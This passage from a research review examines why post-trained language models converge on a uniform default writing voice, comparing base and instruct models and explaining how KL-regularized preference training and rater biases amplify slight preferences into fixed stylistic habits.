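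The models' trait rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.76 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. "Structured", "systematic" and "precise" came near the top, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were in every model's bottom 15. The models differed most on traits in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful". The average standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was 9.2 places for the 20 highest traits, 22.5 for the middle group and 15.7 for the lowest.

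That pattern is partly arithmetic, because a trait can't have an average rank in the top 20 unless most models rank it highly. But random rankings would give a standard deviation of about 40, so the models agreed to some extent even on traits ranked in the middle. They hardly agreed on "poetic", which had a standard deviation of 36.8.

The test's rankings mix the traits that models choose with those they manage to express. If a model chose "poetic" but wrote a tidy list anyway, the judge would probably credit it with "structured". Only that kind of failure would count as a pull toward the default. The character also changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with "poetic" falling from 29th place to 124th and "structured" rising from ninth to first. Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two models share a base model. If they do, later training caused the change.

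The evidence from ordinary writing is more mixed. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared six models in a 2024 collection with six in a 2026 collection, using identical prompts on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. The two groups differed in style, which suggests that models of the same generation share habits. But each model also had its own recognizable profile. Within the 2026 group, contractions ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words, a difference most readers would notice.

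Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show how models can be alike and recognizable at once. They tested 18 models on 25 features of content and style. For each feature, they measured the average distance between two replies by the same model to one prompt (intra), between replies by different models to that prompt (inter), and between random replies to any prompts (random). They combined the three into one score:

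N = (random − inter) / (random − intra)

The score N is 1 when another model's reply is as close to a given reply as a second reply from the model that wrote it, and 0 when it is no closer than a random reply. N was 0.905 for overall meaning, 0.797 for the mix of emotions and 0.715 for the mix of parts of speech, but only 0.115 for opening formulas and 0.101 for closing ones. So the models largely shared their content and broad register, but each had its own stock phrases for beginning and ending a reply.

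A single similarity score does not capture this distinction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models, but replies to the same request would share a topic and format anyway. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two replies expressed different ideas. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Nobody had collected human replies to show how much of it is specific to models.

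The trend over time also depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* and found that models released over three years had become more alike. Qiu and colleagues found the same for overall meaning between 2024 and 2026. But they also found that, on most of the features that changed significantly, each model's outputs had become more like one another and less like those of other models.

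Both the trait test and this comparison relied mainly on smaller or cheaper models. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on phrases and patterns that recur whether or not the situation calls for them, and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. The evidence best supports a broad description of the shared default as orderly, explanatory prose, with mannerisms that vary by model.

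### Low variety and ignored requests

None of this shows that models ignore requests for another voice. Suppose 100 people each ask for an email, then paste in some of their own emails and ask for another in the same voice. Model A writes almost the same polite email for everyone at first, but matches each person's voice once it has samples. Model B's first emails vary widely, from curt to florid. With samples, its emails vary just as widely, but their voices are unrelated to those of the people asking.

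Only Model B fails to write in the voice its users ask for, but a study that left style out of the prompt would find Model A far more homogenized. Pooling the 100 emails written with samples wouldn't reveal this failure, since both models' pools could be equally varied. The researcher has to compare each email with the samples from the user who asked for it.

In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between what a model can produce and what a user can get it to produce. Suppose the ideal email would be worth 10 points to the user, the best one the model could write is worth 9, and the one the user gets is worth 4. The model's limited range accounts for one lost point and poor steering for the other five. They also point out that a model with only one output would score perfectly on steering, because every user would get the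 best it could produce. A study therefore needs to consider both kinds of loss.

Variety can also fall for a good reason. If half of a base model's replies to a request for an email are web-page footers, losing them reduces variety without making the model less useful. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write programs for 108 open-ended tasks. Base models looked more varied on measures that ignored quality, but many of their programs didn't work. Preference-optimized models produced a larger number of distinct working programs because more of their programs worked, even though the working ones were less varied as a group.

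### How far an output moves toward the target

A simple calculation can express the pull toward the default. It is an illustration, not an established test. Treat styles as points in space, with D for the default voice, T for the target voice and x for the output. Progress toward the target is:

λ = (x − D) · (T − D) / |T − D|²

A λ of 0 means the output has made no progress from the default, and 1 means it has gone the full distance. Suppose the horizontal axis measures terseness and the vertical axis measures jokiness, with D = (0, 0), T = (4, 0) and x = (1, 1). Then λ = (1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16, or 0.25. The email has gone a quarter of the way toward the user's terseness. It has also moved one unit sideways, by adding jokes that the user's emails don't contain.

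Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used a similar split to study rewriting. They measured changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from the original text rather than from a default voice. Larger models came closer to making the requested amount of change, but still often changed qualities they hadn't been asked to change. For example, when asked to make text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal as well.

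Outputs can also overshoot, with λ above 1. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,144 detailed personas and a standard personality questionnaire. In the models that followed the assigned traits most faithfully, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists would call a difference of two "huge". The study used questionnaire answers rather than prose, but a model asked to match a user's terse emails would make the same kind of error if it wrote far more tersely than the user does. Training the model to move further from its default would make that error worse.

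An average λ can mislead because it doesn't show how much the outputs vary. Model B's emails scatter around its default regardless of the request, so its average λ is about 0. A model that writes the default email every time has the same average, but its outputs have no spread, and only that model stays near its default. As with authorship embeddings, features common to all machine text can also keep λ below 1 when T is human writing.

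To tell whether post-training caused an instruct model's low λ, a researcher also needs to measure λ for the base model with the same samples in the prompt. If λ is 0.75 for the base model and 0.25 for the instruct model, post-training is the likely cause of the weaker response. If both are 0.25, the samples may be too few, or neither model may be good at using them.

Two models with the same λ can still end at different distances from the target, because their defaults may differ. Suppose the base model's default is (2, 0) and the samples move its output to (2.5, 0). Its λ is also 0.25, but it ends 1.5 units from the target, while the instruct model ends about 3.2 units away. In that case, post-training has left λ unchanged but moved the default further from this user's target. Comparing the same model's unprompted style before and after post-training would reveal that shift, but testing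 whether post-trained models adapt less to examples in the prompt would miss it.

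## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the instruct model made from it should show what post-training changed. But it is difficult to give both models the same task, because a base model doesn't answer requests. Researchers usually give both models the opening of a text that a person wrote, then compare the two continuations with what the person wrote next.

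Three groups that used this method found that post-training generally moved English text away from the human original. Another researcher, who instead set essay questions, found no significant difference and concluded that post-training does not cause the familiar AI style.

### Four versions of one model continue the same stories

Li and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter model from the Olmo family, whose training Ettinger and colleagues documented. They collected 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. They also used 230 stories from Tell Me a Story, a dataset that recruited writers wrote from prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each version of the model write five continuations from each point. The base model received only the story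 so far. The post-trained versions were also told to keep the same tone, style and narrative voice.

The table gives the distance in style between the model's continuations and the human endings, measured as MMD² on StyleDistance vectors. The last column gives the variance across *New Yorker* continuations, scaled so that the variance of the human endings is 1.

| Version | Distance, *The New Yorker* | Distance, Tell Me a Story | Distance, StoryStar | Variance, *The New Yorker* |
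|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.024 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.406 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.532 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.516 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.52 |

On the *New Yorker* stories, SFT and DPO each increased the distance, and RLVR barely changed it. Variance fell by 92% between the base model and the DPO version. On Tell Me a Story, however, the distance fell at every stage, and on StoryStar it was small throughout.

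Li and colleagues suggest this happens because the post-trained versions write in much the same style whatever the story, and that style is close to ordinary amateur fiction. StoryStar authors already write more or less that way, so a continuation in the default voice fits their stories well enough, but it fits a *New Yorker* story less well. In one of their examples, from Tell Me a Story, a painter wakes after an uncanny night. The human writer continues with the smell of bacon and the thought of who must be cooking it. In the RLVR version, the painter sits up slowly, "joints creaking", and feels strangely refreshed.

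Comparisons between the collections support this explanation. The human endings in different collections were up to 0.61 apart, while the RLVR version's continuations of the same stories were at most 0.01 apart. Those figures don't show when the difference disappeared, but the emotional content of the continuations gives a better idea. Li and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the share of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. For the human endings, the share ranged from 23% on StoryStar to 41% in *The New Yorker*, a gap of 18 points. The base model exaggerated the gap to 46 points, and post-training shrank it to 12 after SFT, 4 after DPO and 3 after RLVR. The classifier was right about only two-thirds of test sentences, so the exact figures are rough, but the trend is large.

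The same measurements also show a benefit of post-training. In all three collections, the SFT version came closest to the human share of emotional sentences. The base model's share was 10 to 38 points too high. SFT, the first stage of post-training, brought it within 5 points of the human share, and DPO, the second stage, then took it 5 to 19 points below.

Because a magazine's many authors may naturally vary more than a single model, Li and colleagues measured how much the model's five continuations of the same opening differed from one another. Compared with the base model, the variance was 17% lower after SFT, 63% lower after DPO and 57% lower after RLVR. Variance in simple measures such as comma rate and word length also fell, but by less, and the final version's was 73% of the human level. The researchers did not test whether readers notice the reduced variation.

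### How varied base models are

The base model's variance was six times the human level, but that doesn't mean it can write in six times as many voices. Its distance score was low because its sentences, taken together, covered a range wide enough to overlap with the human range. Individual continuations could still be nothing like the story. Li and colleagues reset the width of the MMD kernel for each comparison, based on how spread out the combined texts were, so the distances in the table are not on exactly the same scale.

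Some of the base model's output was probably not ordinary prose, since its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. The sampling temperature may have contributed. At a temperature of 1, a model picks words according to its own probabilities. Li and colleagues used 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common and may disrupt a base model more than an instruct model, whose predictions tend to be more concentrated.

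The base model also wrote few sentences per continuation, and an average over a few sentences varies more than an average over many. When the researchers compared the continuations as if each had eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50. The three post-trained versions then had variances between 0.27 and 0.44, still far less varied than people.

In a follow-up test on the two collections other than the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's variance was below the human level, at 0.75 and 0.95 of it. Li and colleagues also compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. All three base models varied less than people did on every collection. Post-training reduced the variance in only five of the nine combinations of model and collection, and it increased Llama's variance on all three collections.

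Post-training, however, increased the distance from *New Yorker* style in every model family. The move away from literary prose therefore looks fairly general, while the loss of variety depends on the model and how it was trained.

### Beyond fiction

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, made a similar comparison for several kinds of writing. They took 500 human-written openings, 100 each from student essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit stories and opinion pieces, and had base and instruct versions of the same models continue them. The models came from several families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation, so that length couldn't explain a difference.

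Their first measure was overlap with existing text. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in an index of about 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023. In news articles, the average run was 11.7 words for people, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for instruct models. The order was the same for all five kinds of writing, but the drop from base to instruct ranged from 31% in news to 6% in opinion pieces.

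Overlap is an indirect measure of style. The index includes some of the collections the human texts came from, which inflates the human scores. A base model can also score well by reciting stock passages rather than writing as a person would.

The gap was much wider with AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven that Anand and colleagues tried, flagged 98.5% of the instruct models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The detectors evidently respond to something that post-training adds, since they rarely flagged the base models' texts, which are also machine-written. But a detector can rely on a slight habit if it turns up in nearly every text, so a detection rate of 98.5% shows that the default voice is recognizable but doesn't measure how far it is from human writing.

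These results concern the default voice, not a failure to follow a target voice, because Anand and colleagues didn't ask the instruct models to write in the author's style. They asked for a news article or a short story on a given subject, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the human text. The base models saw more of the author's writing, 75 to 100 tokens. The researchers also found that in most of the models they tested, part of what the detectors pick up corresponds to an identifiable pattern in the model's internal activations.

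Post-training also brought clear benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a sample of the texts and preferred the instruct model's version to the base model's 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance to the task. An AI judge may be biased toward assistant prose, but one of the researchers also favored the instruct models in a small blind rating.

### The shift on Biber's dimensions

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's dimensions to identify what has changed in the writing, which a detector doesn't do. They took texts from BE21, a collection of contemporary British English in many genres, gave 16 models the first 500 words of each, and compared the continuations with the rest of the original text. They asked the instruct models to continue "in the same manner and style", but the base models needed no instruction.

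A person's style also drifts within a text. For example, the second parts of the human texts were less involved and more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. They then combined the six results into one score, which is lower for models closer to the human texts.

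The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best score, with an average shift comparable to the drift within the human texts. The older OpenAI base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the dimension that separates explicit reference from words that depend on the situation, such as "here" and "yesterday". Most other models used much more explicit reference than the human writers. Most also became more informational and less abstract, while the amount of narrative hardly changed.

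One text was a memoir whose author reflects on having used the word "hope" almost as an apology. The Llama base model continued it in the same hesitant, conversational style, while GPT-4.5 wrote that real hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

Milička and colleagues note that their English results agree with those of Reinhart and colleagues (2025), who compared individual features of style and also found base models closer to human writing.

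The scoring method somewhat favors erratic models. It averages shifts in both directions, so a continuation that is far too informational can cancel out one that is far too involved, and a model could score well without matching any single text. Plots of individual texts suggest this did not happen with davinci-002, whose continuations had no marked outliers. Llama's instruct version, however, failed completely on some texts, and those continuations have nearly identical extreme scores. Part of its distance from the human texts may come from these failures rather than from its usual voice.

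Only one of the comparisons is a true before-and-after pair, because davinci-002 has no instruct counterpart in the study. Milička and colleagues also compared two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both modes had been through RLHF. In that comparison, fiction shifted most, while press and academic writing changed little because an assistant's default style is already informational.

Base models showed no advantage in Czech. Neither davinci-002 nor the Llama base model could produce usable Czech text, so there was no working base model to compare with the instruct models. Llama's instruct version couldn't produce usable text either. Claude 3 Opus, an instruct model, scored best, but its score was about as bad as the worst scores in English. The two scales aren't fully comparable, since the Czech analysis uses eight dimensions of its own.

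### The case that post-training is not to blame

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that the AI style comes from what people ask models to write, and that post-training doesn't make it worse. Pretraining data mixes novels, forum posts, code and reports, but users of an assistant mostly ask for explanations, and explanatory documents contain more headings and lists than text in general. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would therefore use more headings in its answers than appear in the data on average. Mahapatra calls this context shift. Certain features then reinforce themselves, so that once a model has written one heading, a second becomes much more likely.

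Anyone who blames post-training for the whole difference between assistant prose and human writing of every kind has to answer this argument. Li and colleagues also found some support for it. Adding a written instruction to the base model's prompt sharply reduced its variety on the *New Yorker* stories.

To test the idea, Mahapatra had 13 models write 1,000 texts each in response to 15 essay questions, on subjects such as remote work and climate change. A program counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divided the rate in the model's texts by the rate in a large sample of human text, so that a ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do. The table shows the average ratio for the four pairs of base and instruct models:

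| Model | Base | Instruct | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The base models' averages were already 3 to 12 times the human rate, as context shift predicts. None of the four differences between base and instruct models was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause the AI style.

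That conclusion doesn't follow from a p-value of 0.26, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. There may still be a real difference. The average rose in three of the four pairs, by between 138% and 1,194%. Even OLMo's thirteenfold increase wasn't statistically significant, so the test could miss large differences. To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

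The test is weak because a few very large ratios dominate the scores. By Mahapatra's own analysis, headings, bullet points and numbered lists account for 98% of the variation in the models' overall scores. OLMo's instruct version used headings 2,097 times as often as the human sample did, and that ratio alone makes up more than four-fifths of its average. The ratio is so large mainly because Mahapatra compared OLMo with a sample of Dolma, a collection of training data in which headings were about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the collection used for most other models. Against the Pile, the ratio for the same texts would be about 2.6.

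Llama 3.1 8B, the only pair whose average fell, has a similar problem. About 60% of the base model's average comes from "delve into", which it used 178 times as often as the human sample did, but the phrase appeared less than once per million tokens in that sample. The Mistral models aren't a proper before-and-after pair, because the base model is version 0.3 and the instruct model is version 0.2. Even two models with the same average could write differently, since one could overuse headings and the other a stock phrase.

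Another of Mahapatra's results suggests that context shift is not the whole explanation. Pythia 410M, a small base model whose training data predates ChatGPT, answered the same essay questions with an average ratio of only 1.13. If formal questions were enough to produce the AI style, Pythia should have shown more of it, although the answers of such a small model may have been off topic.

Context shift probably explains part of the default voice, particularly the headings and lists in answers to essay questions. It is a less convincing explanation for the results of the experiments with human openings. In those experiments, a page of memoir or fiction had already set the context, yet the instruct models still moved toward a more explicit or uniform style.

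### What else differs between the two kinds of model

Most of these experiments changed the prompt along with the model, and a prompt alone can change style a great deal. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with their short instruction and once with a long system prompt that had leaked from ChatGPT, and the style shifted substantially. With the long prompt, the model's English continuations were more like those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like its own with the short prompt. Some of the voice that users attribute to training may therefore come from instructions they never see.

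To measure the effect of the prompt directly, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction that the instruct versions received, as plain text before the story. The table shows the variance in style relative to the human endings. Its figures differ from the earlier ones because the researchers recalculated them on matched sets of stories.

| Collection | Base, story only | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
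|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction reduced the base model's variance from 3.02 to 0.70, and it fell further to 0.52 after SFT. The difference in variance between the base and SFT versions on this collection is therefore mostly an effect of the prompt. On the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference.

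Even with the instruction, the base model still varied its writing between kinds of fiction. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 32 points between *The New Yorker* and StoryStar, compared with 4 points after DPO.

Anand and colleagues tried the opposite control and gave instruct models the base models' raw prompts. Pangram still flagged the instruct version more often, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The average gap in the main experiment was 89 points, so the prompt format may account for a large part of the difference in Llama and Qwen but little of it in Gemma. The raw prompts also made the instruct models write worse, which could have affected the detector's results.

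How a study handles bad output also affects the comparison. Anand and colleagues discarded incoherent base continuations and used an AI judge to help select coherent ones. They did this to make the test harder, so that no base text went undetected just because it was gibberish. But this filtering can make a base model look like a more capable writer than it is, because the remaining texts are better than what a user would typically get. Li and colleagues kept everything, so their figures for the base model include any nonsense it wrote, which can make it look more versatile than it is.

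A third complication is that recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of AI-written text. Milička and colleagues consider davinci-002 relatively free of such text but say they can't rule it out for newer base models such as Llama. A base model trained on it may already write a little like an assistant, which would make the before-and-after difference smaller than the full effect of post-training. The Llama base model's tendency to use "delve into" might be an example, though Mahapatra did not investigate its source. If it came from AI-written text, it would have originated in the post-training of earlier models and reached Llama through pretraining.

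### Why SFT to DPO is the cleaner comparison

Comparing the SFT and DPO versions of one model avoids most of these problems. Both versions use the same chat template and can follow the same instruction, so the prompt doesn't have to change. Neither tends to start generating web-page footers. Both started from the same base model, so any AI-written text in pretraining affected both. In the Olmo experiment, their *New Yorker* continuations were also similar in length, at 94% and 93% of the human word count.

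The DPO stage changed the style even with the same prompt. On the *New Yorker* stories, the distance from the human endings rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Variance fell in all three collections, by 35% on *The New Yorker*, 12% on Tell Me a Story and 79% on StoryStar. Variance among the five continuations of a single opening fell by more than half. SFT had no consistent effect. Compared with the base model that received the instruction, it reduced variance by 26% on *The New Yorker* and Tell Me a Story but increased it by 44% on StoryStar.

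This is the best evidence so far that a stage of post-training narrows a model's style, but it comes from one training recipe and one task. It can't show how much of the default voice had already come from SFT, for example through the GPT-4.1 answers in Olmo 3's training data. The DPO stage also introduced both new example answers and a new training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the narrowing.

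## Why preference training can narrow a model's style

DPO made Olmo's fiction more uniform even when the prompt stayed the same. This can happen even if raters did not want uniform fiction, because the standard training objective can make a model almost always write in a style that only a slight majority of raters preferred.

### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

Call the prompt x and a response y. The starting model, usually the version after SFT, gives the response a probability π_ref(y|x), and the trained model gives it π(y|x). The reward r(x, y) is the response's score. A model trained for reward alone could drift into strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then aims to maximize:

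average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the trained and reference models give every response the same probability. The coefficient β scales the penalty.

At the best balance, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. That requires r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] to have the same value for every response to the prompt. Solving for π gives:

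π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this is the only optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose raters prefer polite emails (style A) to terse ones (style B) 60% of the time, and the starting model writes each half the time. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response. Here the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so r(A) − r(B) = log 1.5. Dividing by β and taking the exponential multiplies the starting odds by 1.5^(1/β):

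| β | Final odds of A to B | Emails in style A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | almost 100% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, for two outcomes, the final probability of a response is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to between the 10th and 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer one response and β = 0.1, the model gives that response 99.9999% of the time.

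A voice combines many such choices, including whether to open with a greeting, apologize or use contractions. Suppose there are ten independent choices, each with two options that the model initially uses equally often, and 60% of raters prefer one of them. After training at β = 0.1, about 84% of emails would contain the majority's preferred option for all ten choices, compared with one in 1,024 before training.

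This amplification can be useful when raters make mistakes. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, and the researchers note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If raters prefer the better answer only 60% of the time because of such errors, a model that gives it 98% of the time improves on them. But if 40% of people really do like terse emails, the same training nearly eliminates a style that many users want.

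### How far the formula reaches

Amplification requires some initial preference. Slocum and colleagues argue that even when people only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal model picks it nearly all the time. That holds at the low end of their range for β but not at the high end. If people prefer one synonym 52% of the time, the model picks it 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01 but only 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

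If raters like two responses exactly equally, training should leave their relative odds unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if the starting model seldom writes in some style, and raters like that style exactly as much as the usual one, it stays rare whatever the value of β.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of the highest average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second view, since a larger penalty means less narrowing. But Slocum and colleagues rightly point out that the penalty combines a bonus for varied output with a bonus for text to which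 the starting model assigns high probability. Because β controls both, a developer can't increase the bonus for variety without also holding the model closer to its starting point. When Slocum and colleagues gave variety its own, larger weight, the replies became more varied.

The formula describes an ideal endpoint, but real training can narrow a model further. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. It gave the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. They then trained it with DPO to prefer correctly formatted answers over badly formatted ones. Nothing in the reward favored one name over another, so the ideal endpoint would have kept the names in their original proportions. The training still reduced variety, especially when the model generated new training examples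 as it went, because its narrower output then became its training data.

According to Lambert, one reason for this narrowing is that reinforcement learning corrects a model only on the kinds of response it produces, so the model can settle on one well-rewarded kind. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this explanation is incomplete. Under common settings, the optimum of the training objective is itself concentrated on a few responses, so even perfect training would narrow the model.

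### Why raters might prefer the same things

The mathematics doesn't determine which style wins. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that it is usually the most familiar one. They cite psychological research showing that people like text that is easy to process, and call the resulting tendency typicality bias. In their model, the reward has an extra term:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise

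Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias toward text to which a base model assigns high probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises π_ref to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. If two styles are equally useful and the starting model uses one 60% of the time, that style's share then rises to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far from zero.

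This is good evidence that predictable text gets higher ratings, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason, because the more predictable of two correct answers may also be clearer or better organized. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

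AI judges, which now supply many of the preferences used in training, seem to have a similar taste. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews studies in which such judges favored text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favors predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

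Zhang and colleagues also suggest a workaround called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses with a probability for each. Models asked for one US state at a time kept naming California and Texas, but when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for a distribution, it gave one close to the states' frequencies in a sample of pretraining text. For creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

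The method may work just as well without the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for many answers and found it no better overall. With 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with a plain prompt and 87% with a verbalized one. Llama 8B covered 92% and 94%, respectively. Even when a prompt restores variety, that doesn't show that typicality bias had removed it.

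In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, adds some practical causes. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is the hardest of these to measure. They also optimize for an average user, which suppresses quirks. The people who create training data are often paid per item, which gives them a reason not to spend long on a rich or complex answer. Lambert thinks post-training adds almost all of the style of current chat models, and says many of the Olmo team prefer models that score lower on popular chat rankings. Lambert's account is an insider's judgment, not a measurement, but it offers a plausible reason for raters to reward prose that is easy to skim.

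### The lighthouse keeper

Familiarity doesn't easily explain some of the models' most conspicuous habits. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary published novels, and it was also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. If models simply fell back on what is typical of human fiction, their characters would have more common names.

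Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo 3's post-training data, which contained 78,958 stories. The share with at least one of the 11 words rose from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories in the training data | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, and Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in training data can't explain why they dominate. They speculate that training steers models toward something safe and away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which are common in the other stories.

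Under a KL penalty, a small preference could have had such a large effect at the optimum. Suppose a model after SFT used these words in 3% of its stories, matching their share in the data. To reach 88.3%, preference training would have to multiply the odds by about 240. At β = 0.1, a 63% preference for stories with these words would be enough. It is unknown whether raters or AI judges had any such preference, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted response in each preference pair. If the rejected responses mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO would not have directly rewarded mentioning them.

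### Narrowing that preferences can't explain

Some of the loss happens before anyone compares two answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B through training. Think learns to reason at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

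| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and Instruct inherited some of its loss of variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which uses a different measure of diversity, found a drop at every stage, from base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR.

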